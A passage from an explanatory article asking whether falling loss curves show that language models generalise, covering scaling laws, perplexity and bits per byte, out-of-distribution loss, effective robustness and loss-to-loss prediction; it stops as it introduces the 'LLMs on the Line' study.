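# Do loss curves show that language models generalise? Loss scaling and the alternative measures

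## What a loss curve measures and what generalisation can mean

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Developers train it on very large amounts of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, so that it gives more probability to the pieces that actually came next. They usually score the model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts. As developers add parameters, training text and computing power ("compute"), the loss on text outside the training data falls so regularly that a short formula, called a scaling law, can often predict it.

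Many people take that curve as evidence that larger models generalise better, meaning that they perform better on cases that were not in their training data. Some also take it as evidence of robustness. Whether the inference holds depends on what the loss measures and on which of several different abilities "generalise" refers to.

### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

A separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into tokens, mostly words and fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the model outputs a probability for every token in that vocabulary. The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. The average over a text is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats.

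Held-out loss is this average on text kept out of training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, collected about 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and reserved 660 million of them as a test set. A newer example, the validation set of the open model OLMo 3, contains 18,523 documents from web crawls, books, scientific papers, Reddit, code and Wikipedia. *Byte Language Models* (2026) also uses this set. A model's held-out loss is always measured on a particular mixture of text that someone chose.

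Sometimes researchers skip the held-out set. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a smoothed version of the training loss instead. If a model sees each passage only once, every new batch of text is still unfamiliar at the moment the model predicts it, so the training loss estimates the held-out loss without bias. (The reasoning strains a little for their final model, Chinchilla, whose training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times.)

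Papers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.02 is a perplexity of about 7.5, roughly equivalent to guessing among seven or eight equally likely tokens. Both numbers are per token, so they can mislead when comparing models with different tokenizers. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) gives the example of a model tested on text in a script absent from its training data. The tokenizer splits the text into tiny units, down to single bytes, and dividing the total loss by this larger number of tokens lowers the perplexity even though the model has not learned the language.

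Bits per byte is the usual remedy, because the number of bytes belongs to the text and not to the tokenizer:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss per token ÷ ln 2)

A loss of 2.0 nats per token equals 0.64 bits per byte if tokens average 4.5 bytes. Bits per byte is not fully independent of tokenization, although *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) presents it that way, which is the common view. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, computed bits per byte for untrained models that spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. A measure independent of tokenization would give these models equal scores, but their scores varied with vocabulary size. A bigger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but a higher loss on each token, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the score is best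 at a vocabulary of about 24,000. They also examined 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents with different tokenizers. The correlation between bits per byte and the score on four benchmarks ranged from +0.02 to −0.30, where a perfect relationship would be −1. Bits per byte can safely be compared within a family of models that share a tokenizer, because on a given text it is then just the loss times a constant.

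### Training curves and scaling curves

People use "loss curve" for two kinds of plot. A training curve plots one model's loss against training steps over a single run. A scaling curve has one point per finished run and shows how the final loss depends on model size, data or compute.

A scaling curve read off the middle of a training curve is inaccurate because developers normally make smaller weight adjustments towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss further. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from the middle of a long run has not gone through that phase, so its loss is higher than that of a shorter run planned to stop at that point. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this error helped lead Kaplan and colleagues, who had fitted simpler power laws two years earlier, to recommend increasing model size faster than the amount of training data.

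Their own study trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. To the final losses they fitted what everyone now calls the Chinchilla formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five letters are constants to be fitted.

- E is the loss of an ideal predictor. Even a complete knowledge of how people write would leave some uncertainty about the next word, so E is above zero. It should correspond to the entropy of natural text.
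- A/N^α is the penalty for finite size. A perfectly trained model with N parameters still falls short of the ideal predictor.
- B/D^β is the penalty for finite training, because the model takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and got a clearly better fit with E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. They traced the discrepancy to rounding in the published exponents and to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. With the corrected values, doubling the number of parameters removes about a fifth of the size penalty and does not change the other two terms.

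For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the correction raises the predicted loss from 1.92 (using the original unrounded constants) to 1.97, a difference of under 3%. But it lowers the estimate of how much of that loss is above the floor from 0.23 nats to 0.16. So the formula can predict the loss accurately even when its estimate of the remaining possible improvement is quite uncertain.

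That uncertainty remains because nobody can observe the floor, which in theory is the lowest loss any predictor can reach, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sets out. Among the models in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has the lowest loss on recent text, at 0.334 nats per byte against a fitted floor of 0.317. The estimated gap is about 5%, but the floor is an extrapolation, and other results in the paper depend on the value assumed for it. A fitted floor can also include loss from patterns that were too hard for every model in the fit.

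### Six claims behind one word

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli et al., 2022) reviewed 449 papers on generalisation in language processing and found little agreement on what good generalisation is or how to test for it. For decades the standard method was to split one dataset at random into training and test parts. Models scored very high on these splits but failed when the genre, the population of writers or the formulation of the problem changed. Some of the review's categories, such as grammatical generalisation, matter less here. Six claims are worth distinguishing when reading a loss curve.

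| Claim | What is new at test time | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution generalisation | The text, though not its source | Loss on unseen web pages after training on web pages |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation | The source of the text | Loss or accuracy on court rulings after training on web pages |
| Transfer to tasks | The job | Accuracy on exam questions, with no further training |
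| Transfer after fine-tuning | The job and the weights, which further training on a smaller dataset has changed | Accuracy on medical questions after such training |
| Robustness to rewording | The wording, while the right answer stays the same | The same question in ten phrasings |
| Adversarial robustness | A change that someone chose in order to cause an error | A search for the phrasing that makes the model fail |

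Held-out loss directly measures only in-distribution generalisation. In the strict sense, a model generalises in distribution if it does as well on new text as on its training text. With a single pass over the data, the two losses are nearly equal at every model size, which is why Hoffmann and colleagues could use one in place of the other. A falling curve therefore shows that larger models predict text from the same source better. It doesn't show that the gap between training and new text shrinks with size, since that gap is small even for small models.

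Each of the other claims needs an extra premise to connect it to the loss. OOD generalisation requires that improvement on one source carries over to another. Adversarial robustness needs a much stronger premise, because a model can do well on average on ordinary text and still do arbitrarily badly on the worst input someone can find.

Loss depends on confidence as well as correctness, so a more accurate model can have a higher loss even when both are measured on the same test data. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) derives the loss of a model that answers yes-or-no questions, always with the same confidence c, and is right a fraction a of the time. Its loss is −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c). A model that is right 80% of the time with 80% confidence therefore has a loss of 0.50, while one that is right 85% of the time with 99% confidence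 has a loss of 0.70. The second model makes fewer mistakes, but its loss is higher because each mistake made with 99% confidence adds much more to the loss than one made with 80% confidence.

To check whether this happens in practice, they trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to say whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The training strings had at most 16 digits. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps and compared loss with accuracy across checkpoints. On unseen strings of up to 16 digits the correlation was −0.94, so lower loss went with higher accuracy. On strings of 128 digits the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the highest losses. They chose this task because transformers are known to struggle with longer versions of it, so the result shows that lower loss can go with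 lower accuracy when the test data differ from the training data, but gives little indication of how often this happens.

### What an average hides

Suppose that 99% of the tokens in a test text are ordinary and 1% are critical, in the sense that the usefulness of the whole passage depends on them: the digit in a dosage, the "not" in a legal clause. Two models have these losses:

| | Ordinary tokens | Critical tokens | Average loss | Probability of the right critical token |
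|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.02 | 1.8% |
| Model B | 2.01 | 3.01 | 2.02 | 4.9% |

The averages are identical (0.99 × 2.00 + 0.01 × 4.00 for A, 0.99 × 2.01 + 0.01 × 3.01 for B), so the two models look the same on any loss curve. Yet B gives the right critical token 2.7 times the probability that A does. If an answer needs three such tokens, B is about 20 times as likely to produce all of them. Reducing A's loss on critical tokens by a full nat, with nothing else changed, would lower the average by 0.01, which is about the precision to which Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses off the Chinchilla chart.

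The numbers are invented, but tokens in real text also differ in how much they matter. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) identifies critical tokens in worked solutions by swapping a single token and checking whether the final answer is still right. In one example, the answer stays right when "calculate" is replaced with "determine", but not when "consider" is replaced with "break". Only a small fraction of tokens are critical, yet the standard loss weights all tokens equally.

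Veličković and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for a model that can copy a string of zeros of any length with near certainty. If the last zero in a very long string is changed to a one, the output of the kind of transformer they study hardly changes, so the model writes zeros to the end and gets the copy wrong. Only one prediction is bad, and the loss is averaged over the whole string, so as the string grows, the loss on the failed copy approaches the loss on the perfect one. The proof assumes that the model always outputs its most probable token and that the loss from a single error has an upper limit. The researchers saw the same pattern, though noisier, with Gemma 3 4B, a small general-purpose model from Google.

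An average can also combine parts that move in opposite directions. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) splits the loss into three components. Two fall during training, while the third, labelled "confidence", rises.

### The argument from falling loss to general ability

None of this stopped people from drawing large conclusions from loss curves, and they had a serious argument for doing so. Its best-known statement is Branwen (2020), in *The scaling hypothesis*, an essay on OpenAI's model GPT-3. A critic who writes as nost restated it step by step in a forum post, nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*:

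1. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data. This needs no new ideas, so somebody will do it.
2. The fall could continue all the way down to the entropy of text.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large fraction of all human abilities. If it cannot write a textbook on advanced geometry, say, it is still losing some probability on the textbooks that exist.
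4. **The reductions in loss that developers can actually achieve make models more capable fast enough to matter.**

Step 1 has a good record, with limits. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, as *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* recounts. The Chinchilla formula does less well at this. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that its predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted run widens. Step 2 is difficult because the floor is uncertain, and nost concedes that scaling might bottom out earlier.

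Step 3 rests on an idea about compression. To predict text it has never seen, a model has to find compact regularities rather than just memorise, and the most compact account of a text may be a model of whatever produced it. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, quote the remark and treat the idea as connecting a weak scaling hypothesis, that loss falls as a power law of compute, to a strong one, that new cognitive abilities follow.

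Nost accepts the first three steps but disputes step 4, the one that later evidence tests. Even if the first three are true, the abilities people care about could appear only in the "very last tiny sliver of loss" above the floor, which would take many orders of magnitude more compute to reach. Enthusiasts believed otherwise mainly because GPT-3 had a much lower loss than GPT-2 and seemed much smarter.

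Nost thought that evidence weak. The GPT-3 tests gave the model a few solved examples in its prompt and asked it to continue. A larger model may score higher because it is better at the task or because it is better at guessing which task the examples illustrate, and the score doesn't show which. On most of the tests, GPT-3 did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. Nost also objected to averaging over quality. In long samples, the bigger models seemed to break down later but just as completely. In GPT-3's summary of a Harry Potter film, for example, Dumbledore is killed and is later alive in the hospital wing.

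By November 2021 nost no longer fully endorsed the post, and had added notes about a tuning method that made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size, and about early results in which some task scores jumped with scale. The accompanying forecast, that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, now looks wrong. This does not settle step 4, because the later systems also had a great deal of training beyond next-token prediction, and we cannot tell from their abilities alone how much of the improvement came with the fall in pretraining loss.

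Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also object that the strong hypothesis, as its proponents usually state it, cannot be refuted, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or at what loss. The weak hypothesis can easily be tested by checking whether the loss follows the power law. To test step 4, someone has to name the ability first and measure it separately from the loss.

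## Loss on text from other sources: the 2020 scaling-law experiments

The smallest step beyond held-out loss is to measure loss on text from a different source. If larger models get their lower loss by learning patterns specific to one collection of web pages, their loss on books or encyclopedia articles should stop improving at some point, even as their loss on the web pages keeps falling. Kaplan and colleagues tested this in 2020 and listed the result among their paper's main findings.

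### One training set and four other sources

The researchers trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion parameters on WebText2, their collection of pages linked from Reddit. These counts exclude the embeddings, the tables of numbers that represent each token and position, because the trend is cleaner without them. The researchers tested the models on a reserved part of WebText2 and on text from four other sources: Books Corpus, English Wikipedia, Common Crawl (a bulk crawl of the web) and a second collection of books, taken from the internet.

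On WebText2, models with enough data and training time followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, with N_c = 8.8 × 10^13

Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, and increasing N tenfold multiplies it by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84. The formula gives a loss of 2.74 nats (a perplexity of 15.5) for a model with 150 million parameters and 2.30 nats (a perplexity of 10.0) for one with 1.5 billion. Unlike the later Chinchilla formula, this one has no floor, so taken literally it implies that the loss approaches zero as N grows. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve had to level off before reaching zero, but saw no sign of this in their data.

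The loss on the other four sources also fell, "in direct parallel" with the loss on WebText2 and with nearly the same exponent. The gains did not become specific to the kind of web pages Reddit users favoured at any model size.

In a second, more informative comparison, Kaplan and colleagues compared one large model at many points during its training with smaller models that had finished theirs. When the partly trained large model and a finished small one had the same loss on WebText2, they also had about the same loss on the other texts. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that generalisation depends "almost exclusively on the in-distribution validation loss", and not on how long a model has trained or how close it is to convergence.

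Among models of about 1.5 billion parameters, the number of layers made no difference either. A 12-layer model overfit on the internet books, so the researchers plotted its score from an earlier point in training. They called the overfitting surprising and had not seen it in any other experiment.

### What a constant offset means

In the summary of their findings, Kaplan and colleagues describe the gap between the curves as "a roughly constant offset in the loss", a fixed penalty for leaving the training distribution. In the chart's caption, they call the offset small and "very slowly growing", but they give no figure for the growth in either place.

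Adding a fixed amount δ to the loss multiplies the perplexity by e^δ, so an offset in nats is easier to picture as a ratio of perplexities. If the loss on books is always 0.30 nats higher than on WebText2, the perplexity on books is always 35% higher. For the smaller of the two models above, that means 21.0 on books against 15.5 on WebText2, and for the larger, 13.5 against 10.0. If the offset grew with model size, the ratio would increase too.

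The statement about exponents doesn't quite fit either description. If the loss on books started 0.30 nats higher at 150 million parameters and fell with the same exponent, 0.076, the offset would shrink to 0.25 by 1.5 billion. An exponent of 0.068 would keep the offset at 0.30, and one of 0.065 would increase it to 0.32. All three exponents could be called "nearly identical", and the differences between the resulting offsets are only a few times the variation of about 0.02 that the team saw between runs with different random seeds. The choice of description hardly matters over one order of magnitude, but it would matter for extrapolation over several.

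The offset reflects differences in difficulty as well as failed transfer, because some texts are harder than others for any model to predict. In *Paloma*, a benchmark of perplexity on 546 kinds of English text and code, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) found that models had higher perplexity on short posts from the social network Gab than on long threads from the message board 4chan. They attributed the difference mostly to length, because a long thread gives the model more context to predict from. Training a second model on the other source and comparing both models' losses on that source could separate difficulty from transfer. The stability of the offset reported by Kaplan and colleagues is more informative than its size, which is hard to interpret because they trained only on WebText2.

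### Later evidence from more varied text

Some later results agree well with the 2020 finding. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) trained 63 copies of a small eight-layer model on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens of filtered web text. They corrupted between none and half of the training samples by swapping tokens at random, then fitted the loss as a function of the amount and quality of the data. On held-out text from the training source, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.396 in the amount of data, towards a floor of 3.44 nats. On a separate dataset not used in training, the exponent was 0.391 and the floor was 4.54 nats.

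For clean data, Subramanyam and colleagues' fitted formulas put the offset between the two losses at 1.19 nats with 100 million tokens and 1.12 with 10 billion. The offset is nearly constant over a hundredfold increase in data, but it is large, equivalent to a perplexity about three times as high. The experiment varied the data but not the model size, and the paper does not name the unseen dataset, so readers can't judge how much it differed from the training text.

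*SuperValid* (2026) uses a validation set of passages that expand and rewrite the knowledge behind benchmark questions into varied contexts. The loss on these passages also fell log-linearly, in models with 10 million to 324 million active parameters (the parameters used to process any one token).

The clearest limit on the 2020 result is the choice of test sources. Books, Wikipedia and general web pages are mostly ordinary English prose, and so is WebText2. Magnusson and colleagues tested on a wider range of text. They trained six 1-billion-parameter models with the same settings, each on a different corpus. Three of the corpora contained only filtered Common Crawl pages, and the other three also included curated sources such as scientific papers or code.

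The three models with mixed training data kept stable gaps between sources as training went on, much as Kaplan and colleagues would have predicted. The gaps were not stable for the three Common Crawl models, whose perplexity on some sources was very high and sometimes rose with further training. One of them reached a perplexity of 391,171 on a collection of papers that keeps the typesetting code, and 14 on an overlapping collection of academic papers processed differently, a difference in loss of more than 10 nats. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 50,000, so this model did much worse than chance on the first collection, which requires confident wrong predictions.

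These cases are extreme, and Magnusson and colleagues also found that adding parameters or training tokens improved the fit to nearly all of the 546 domains. But the cases show that "almost exclusively" holds only for a fixed training set and test text that resembles it. Researchers have since fitted power laws that directly relate a model's loss on one dataset to its loss on another, and these laws also depend on the training data.

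Smaller differences in the text produce smaller departures. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models on three corpora, with compute ranging over a factor of 100. They measured the loss on written English from different countries and tracked its ratio to the loss on American English:

G(F) = γF^Δβ

Here F is compute, γ is the initial disparity and Δβ is the difference in the rate of improvement. The gap narrows if Δβ is negative and widens if it is positive. The loss fell for every country. With each tenfold increase in compute, the gap relative to American English narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5% for Canada, hardly changed for Singapore, and widened by 0.3 to 0.9% for Nigeria and Sri Lanka. The gap tended to narrow more, or widen less, for countries that had more English speakers online when the texts were collected (a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 over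 ten varieties of English).

Most of this is consistent with a constant offset, because a gap that stays constant in nats becomes a larger fraction of the loss as the loss falls. Under Kaplan and colleagues' compute law, the loss falls by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute, so a constant gap equal to 5% of the loss would grow to 5.6% of it. The widening for Nigeria is about that size. Canada is the better counterexample, because its gap narrowed as a fraction of a falling loss and so must have shrunk in nats too.

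The departure was much bigger on exam questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, Held and colleagues found that models trained on openly licensed text started with a loss 29% worse on the humanities than on science and technology. At the largest compute budget, the difference was within 5%. So the penalty for a change of text can shrink, hold steady or grow, and one set of parallel curves is a poor guide to which will happen with a new source.

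### The same average on different text

These experiments all measure average loss over tokens, which can fall without any improvement on the tokens that matter. Magnusson and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion parameters on pages from 100 websites and found that 5% of the strings in the vocabulary accounted for roughly half of the total loss. These were the most frequent strings, which are common in any English source, so some of the parallel improvement across sources could come from better prediction of the same common words and punctuation. Kaplan and colleagues reported average losses for each source, which can't separate this from progress on the content specific to books or encyclopedias.

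"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" leaves to later work the question of whether continued improvement in the loss leads to improvement on language tasks. It also suggests that the smooth curve might hide qualitative changes in what models can do, just as steady growth in the whole economy doesn't show which technologies are behind it. The paper has no theory of why the laws hold, which makes it difficult to know when to trust them. Many later uses of the paper go beyond what it supports, which is that among transformers trained on the same web text, the one that predicts that text better will usually predict other English prose better too.

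### Two counterexamples from outside natural language

Even this narrower claim describes what was observed on certain data, and next-token training does not guarantee that it holds. Two studies of transformers trained on biological and chemical data show how it can fail. Because neither model was trained on natural language, the studies do not show how often the same failures occur with English text.

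In *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation*, Sharipov, Mukhtarov and Molybog (2026) treated the gene activity of a cell as a kind of text. A tokenizer compressed the activity of 18,080 genes into eight tokens, and the transformer learned to continue sequences of 32 cells of the same type. The loss on held-out cells from the training source followed a law of the Chinchilla form, which predicted the loss of four further runs to within 0.5%. As the loss fell, the average gene profile of the generated cells came closer to that of real ones, with a correlation of −0.99 between loss and similarity over ten checkpoints.

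The researchers also tracked the loss on a second dataset, made up of untreated cells from a benchmark on how cells respond to interventions. That loss dropped for the first few hundred steps and then rose for the rest of the run, ending higher than it began, while the validation loss kept falling. This happened at every model size and amount of data they tried, although their largest model had only 84 million parameters.

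Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain why the model gets worse on the benchmark, because training and validation loss ended almost equal in a representative run, at 3.10 and 3.09. Sharipov and colleagues suggest a mismatch in composition. The training atlas spans many tissues and studies, the benchmark covers a much narrower range, and the model gradually fits the atlas at the expense of the benchmark. In such a run, validation loss alone isn't enough to predict loss on other data, since an early and a late checkpoint can do equally well on the benchmark with very different validation losses. Something similar may have happened, more mildly, to the 12-layer model that overfit on internet books.

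In chemistry the loss on unfamiliar data improved, but the output didn't. Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*, trained models with 0.5 million to 1 billion parameters on molecules written as strings of characters. They tested them on a random sample of held-out molecules and on the molecules least similar to the training set. With training data from PubChem, a large public database, the loss on the dissimilar molecules fell from 2.4 times the ordinary held-out loss in the smallest model to 1.3 times in the largest. By the standard of the 2020 experiments this is better than parallel improvement. (On two smaller training sets the gap widened with size.)

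Balaji and colleagues then had the models generate 30,000 molecules each and measured the distance between the statistics of these molecules and those of real ones, where lower is better. Between 5 million and 32 million parameters, the PubChem models' loss fell from 54.1 to 48.1 bits per molecule, but the distance rose from 2.8 to 5.1. On the two smaller training sets, where the gap in loss had widened, the distance fell steeply with model size. In both cases, the trend in out-of-distribution loss wrongly indicated whether larger models generated better molecules.

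They also fine-tuned the models to design molecules with particular properties, allowing 10,000 calls to a scoring program for each task. The total score over 22 tasks was 16.45 for a model with 5 million parameters and 16.68 for one with 1 billion, pretrained with about 40,000 times as much compute. This second result is weaker evidence against loss as a measure. Balaji and colleagues point out that with so few scoring calls, the benchmark mainly measures how efficiently the fine-tuning uses them, and a small model is enough for that if it can propose valid and varied molecules. Harder design tasks might still show a difference between the large and small models.

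## How the choice of training data shifts the link between losses

Loss on one source can follow loss on another in ways other than a constant offset. Researchers in image classification found a similar pattern in accuracy and worked out how to measure a model's departure from it. Their approach later helped to show that the relationship in language models depends mostly on the training data.

### Accuracy on the line

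In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many kinds of image classifier, from nearest-neighbour methods to deep networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on new images from the training source against its accuracy on images from a different source. In many cases the points lay almost exactly on a line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested on a rebuilt version of it, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation (R² = 0.997). For satellite photographs taken in later years than the training images, R² was 0.984.

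The models were less accurate on the new images, by an amount that their in-distribution accuracy predicted. More training data from the same source, longer training and different settings changed a model's accuracy on both the original and the new images, but the two accuracies still followed the same linear relationship.

The line is straight only on a suitable scale. Miller and colleagues used the probit scale, which turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, the step from 98% to 99% is about ten times as large as the step from 50% to 51%.

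A year earlier, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had used such a line as a baseline. If β(x) is the OOD accuracy that the line gives for a model with in-distribution accuracy x, the effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(in-distribution accuracy of f)

Suppose the line predicts 60% OOD accuracy for a model with 80% in-distribution accuracy, and the model scores 66%. Its effective robustness is 6 percentage points. If the line has a slope of 1 on the probit scale, a model on the line would need about 84% in-distribution accuracy to reach 66% OOD. A second model has 90% in-distribution accuracy and scores 74% OOD. Its OOD accuracy is higher than the first model's, but its effective robustness is negative because the line predicts about 76%.

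High effective robustness isn't always worth having. If developers had made the 66% model by applying a robustness technique to an ordinary model with accuracies of 85% and 67%, the technique would have added 6 points of effective robustness but lowered OOD accuracy by one point. Taori and colleagues call the change in OOD accuracy relative robustness, and they found real cases where the two measures conflict. On one test built from video frames, models trained to resist adversarial images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5.

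Taori and colleagues tested 204 models. Training on larger and more diverse data was the only intervention that helped with several natural changes of source. On new collections of images the gains were small, 1.1 to 2.1 points for the most notable examples, and some models trained on far more data gained nothing. On two tests built from video frames, only one of the models trained on more data combined high accuracy with substantial effective robustness (2.4 and 7.4 points).

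"Larger language models generalise better" can mean that they have better OOD performance or that they have higher effective robustness. If larger models merely sit further along the line relating in-distribution to OOD performance, they do better on unfamiliar data because they do better on familiar data, and their effective robustness is still zero.

### Where the line breaks down

The correlation is weak for some changes of source. In Camelyon17, models classify tissue samples by whether they contain tumour, and the OOD samples come from a hospital absent from the training data. Miller and colleagues' models with 95% in-distribution accuracy had accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new hospital's samples. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs also gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44, but R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels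 as the photographs.

That fits a simple theory they propose. They prove that linear classifiers fall close to a line if each of the two classes forms a bell-shaped cloud of points, and the change of source rescales the clouds and shifts their centres in a random direction. The proof requires the direction to be unrelated to the models. If an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction, the relationship can be far from linear. Pretraining can also break the relationship, though in a more desirable way, when the extra data contain information about the change.

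*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports cases where in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance are negatively correlated. This can happen when a pattern that helps on the training distribution misleads on the new one. If cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand in the training images, and the new images swap the backgrounds, a model that relies more on the background will score higher on images like the training ones and lower on the new ones.

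*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* reports experiments on Camelyon17 that retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks, each with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, out-of-distribution accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose. The trend was faint because in-distribution accuracy varied so little, but it became obvious with a training method that pushes models to rely on different features. Four of five other datasets also showed inverse patterns, to differing extents. The pattern vanished when all ten networks were plotted together using only the models trained for ten passes, which the paper gives as the reason earlier studies missed it.

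Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, add that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. A tight correlation therefore depends partly on which models the researchers chose to plot. The same caution applies to language models, since most studies compare models built in conventional ways.

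### A power law between losses

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, looked for a similar relationship in the losses of language models. They found that a curve usually fits better than a straight line. For a model trained on one source and tested on another, their formula is

L_new ≈ K × (L_own − E_own)^κ + E_new

- L_own is the model's loss on its training source, and E_own is the floor for that loss, so the bracket contains the part that could still be removed.
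- L_new is the same model's loss on the other data.
- E_new is the lowest loss on the other data that a model trained on this source could reach, with unlimited size and training. It depends on both datasets.
- K sets the steepness of the curve and κ its shape. If κ is 1, the curve is a straight line. If κ is above 1, each further reduction in L_own buys less on the other data, and if κ is below 1 it buys more.

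This is a power law shifted by the two floors. When K and κ both equal 1, it reduces to the constant offset that Kaplan and colleagues described.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used six training sets: FineWeb (general web pages), FineWeb-Edu (a selection of FineWeb's more educational pages), SlimPajama and SmolLM Corpus (both mixtures), ProofPile 2 (mathematics) and StarCoder (only code). On each, they trained 88 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They then trained one model with 3.3 billion parameters per dataset, using 20 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, and found that the curves usually extrapolated to these larger models.

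The same formula also fits the relationship between the losses of two models that have the same number of parameters and training tokens but different training data, with each model evaluated on its own data. The exponents ranged from 0.88 to 1.13 across all pairs of datasets, but K varied more, from 0.55 to 1.72. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that the same increase in scale can reduce the loss by substantially different amounts on different datasets. These fits don't measure transfer, because each model is evaluated only on the source it was trained on.

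In the transfer experiments, many curves between text datasets were also close to straight. The main exceptions were curves to StarCoder from datasets with little or no code. These flattened as the loss on English fell, so further improvement on English eventually brought little improvement on code. The fitted floors also implied that a model trained on one dataset, even without limit, would remain clearly worse on another than a model trained directly on it. This held even for SlimPajama and SmolLM Corpus, which look similar.

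The curves bent more for task loss, the loss on the correct answer to a question. For models trained on FineWeb-Edu, the fitted κ was 1.08 for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday description, and 0.36 for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Putting their fitted constants into the formula gives:

| Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Task loss on HellaSwag | Task loss on ARC-Easy |
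|---|---|---|
| 2.97 | 3.05 | 4.75 |
| 2.47 | 2.56 | 3.72 |
| 2.22 | 2.33 | 2.91 |

HellaSwag loss falls by nearly the same amount as the FineWeb-Edu loss throughout. For each nat that the FineWeb-Edu loss falls, ARC-Easy loss falls by about 2.1 nats in the first step and 3.2 in the second. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that science questions may resemble a rare part of the training data that only larger or longer-trained models fit.

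This gives some support to nost's worry about the "last tiny sliver of loss". The bottom row is 0.25 nats above the fitted FineWeb-Edu floor, roughly where the 3.3-billion-parameter model should be. There, the fitted curve for ARC-Easy still has 2.8 nats to fall, more than it has fallen since the top row. The exact figure is uncertain because the floors are estimates, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues name errors in them as the most likely reason for a bad prediction.

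They also tested the method on a practical problem, in which a developer has a large model trained on FineWeb-Edu and eight small models trained on a new dataset, and wants to predict the task loss of a large model trained on the new dataset. Predictions from the FineWeb-Edu losses were off by 1.6% on average for HellaSwag and 10.2% for ARC-Easy. Assuming the new data would make no difference gave errors of 9.2% and 24.8%, which roughly measure how much the choice of data matters when model size and training length stay the same.

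### Changing one thing at a time

Brandfonbrener and colleagues used a single architecture and training recipe, so their curves could have depended on those as well as on the data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested these factors separately in *LLMs on the Line*, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. They plotted the loss-to-loss curve for one kind of model, changed one part of the set-up, retrained from scratch and checked whether the new checkpoints fell on the old curve.

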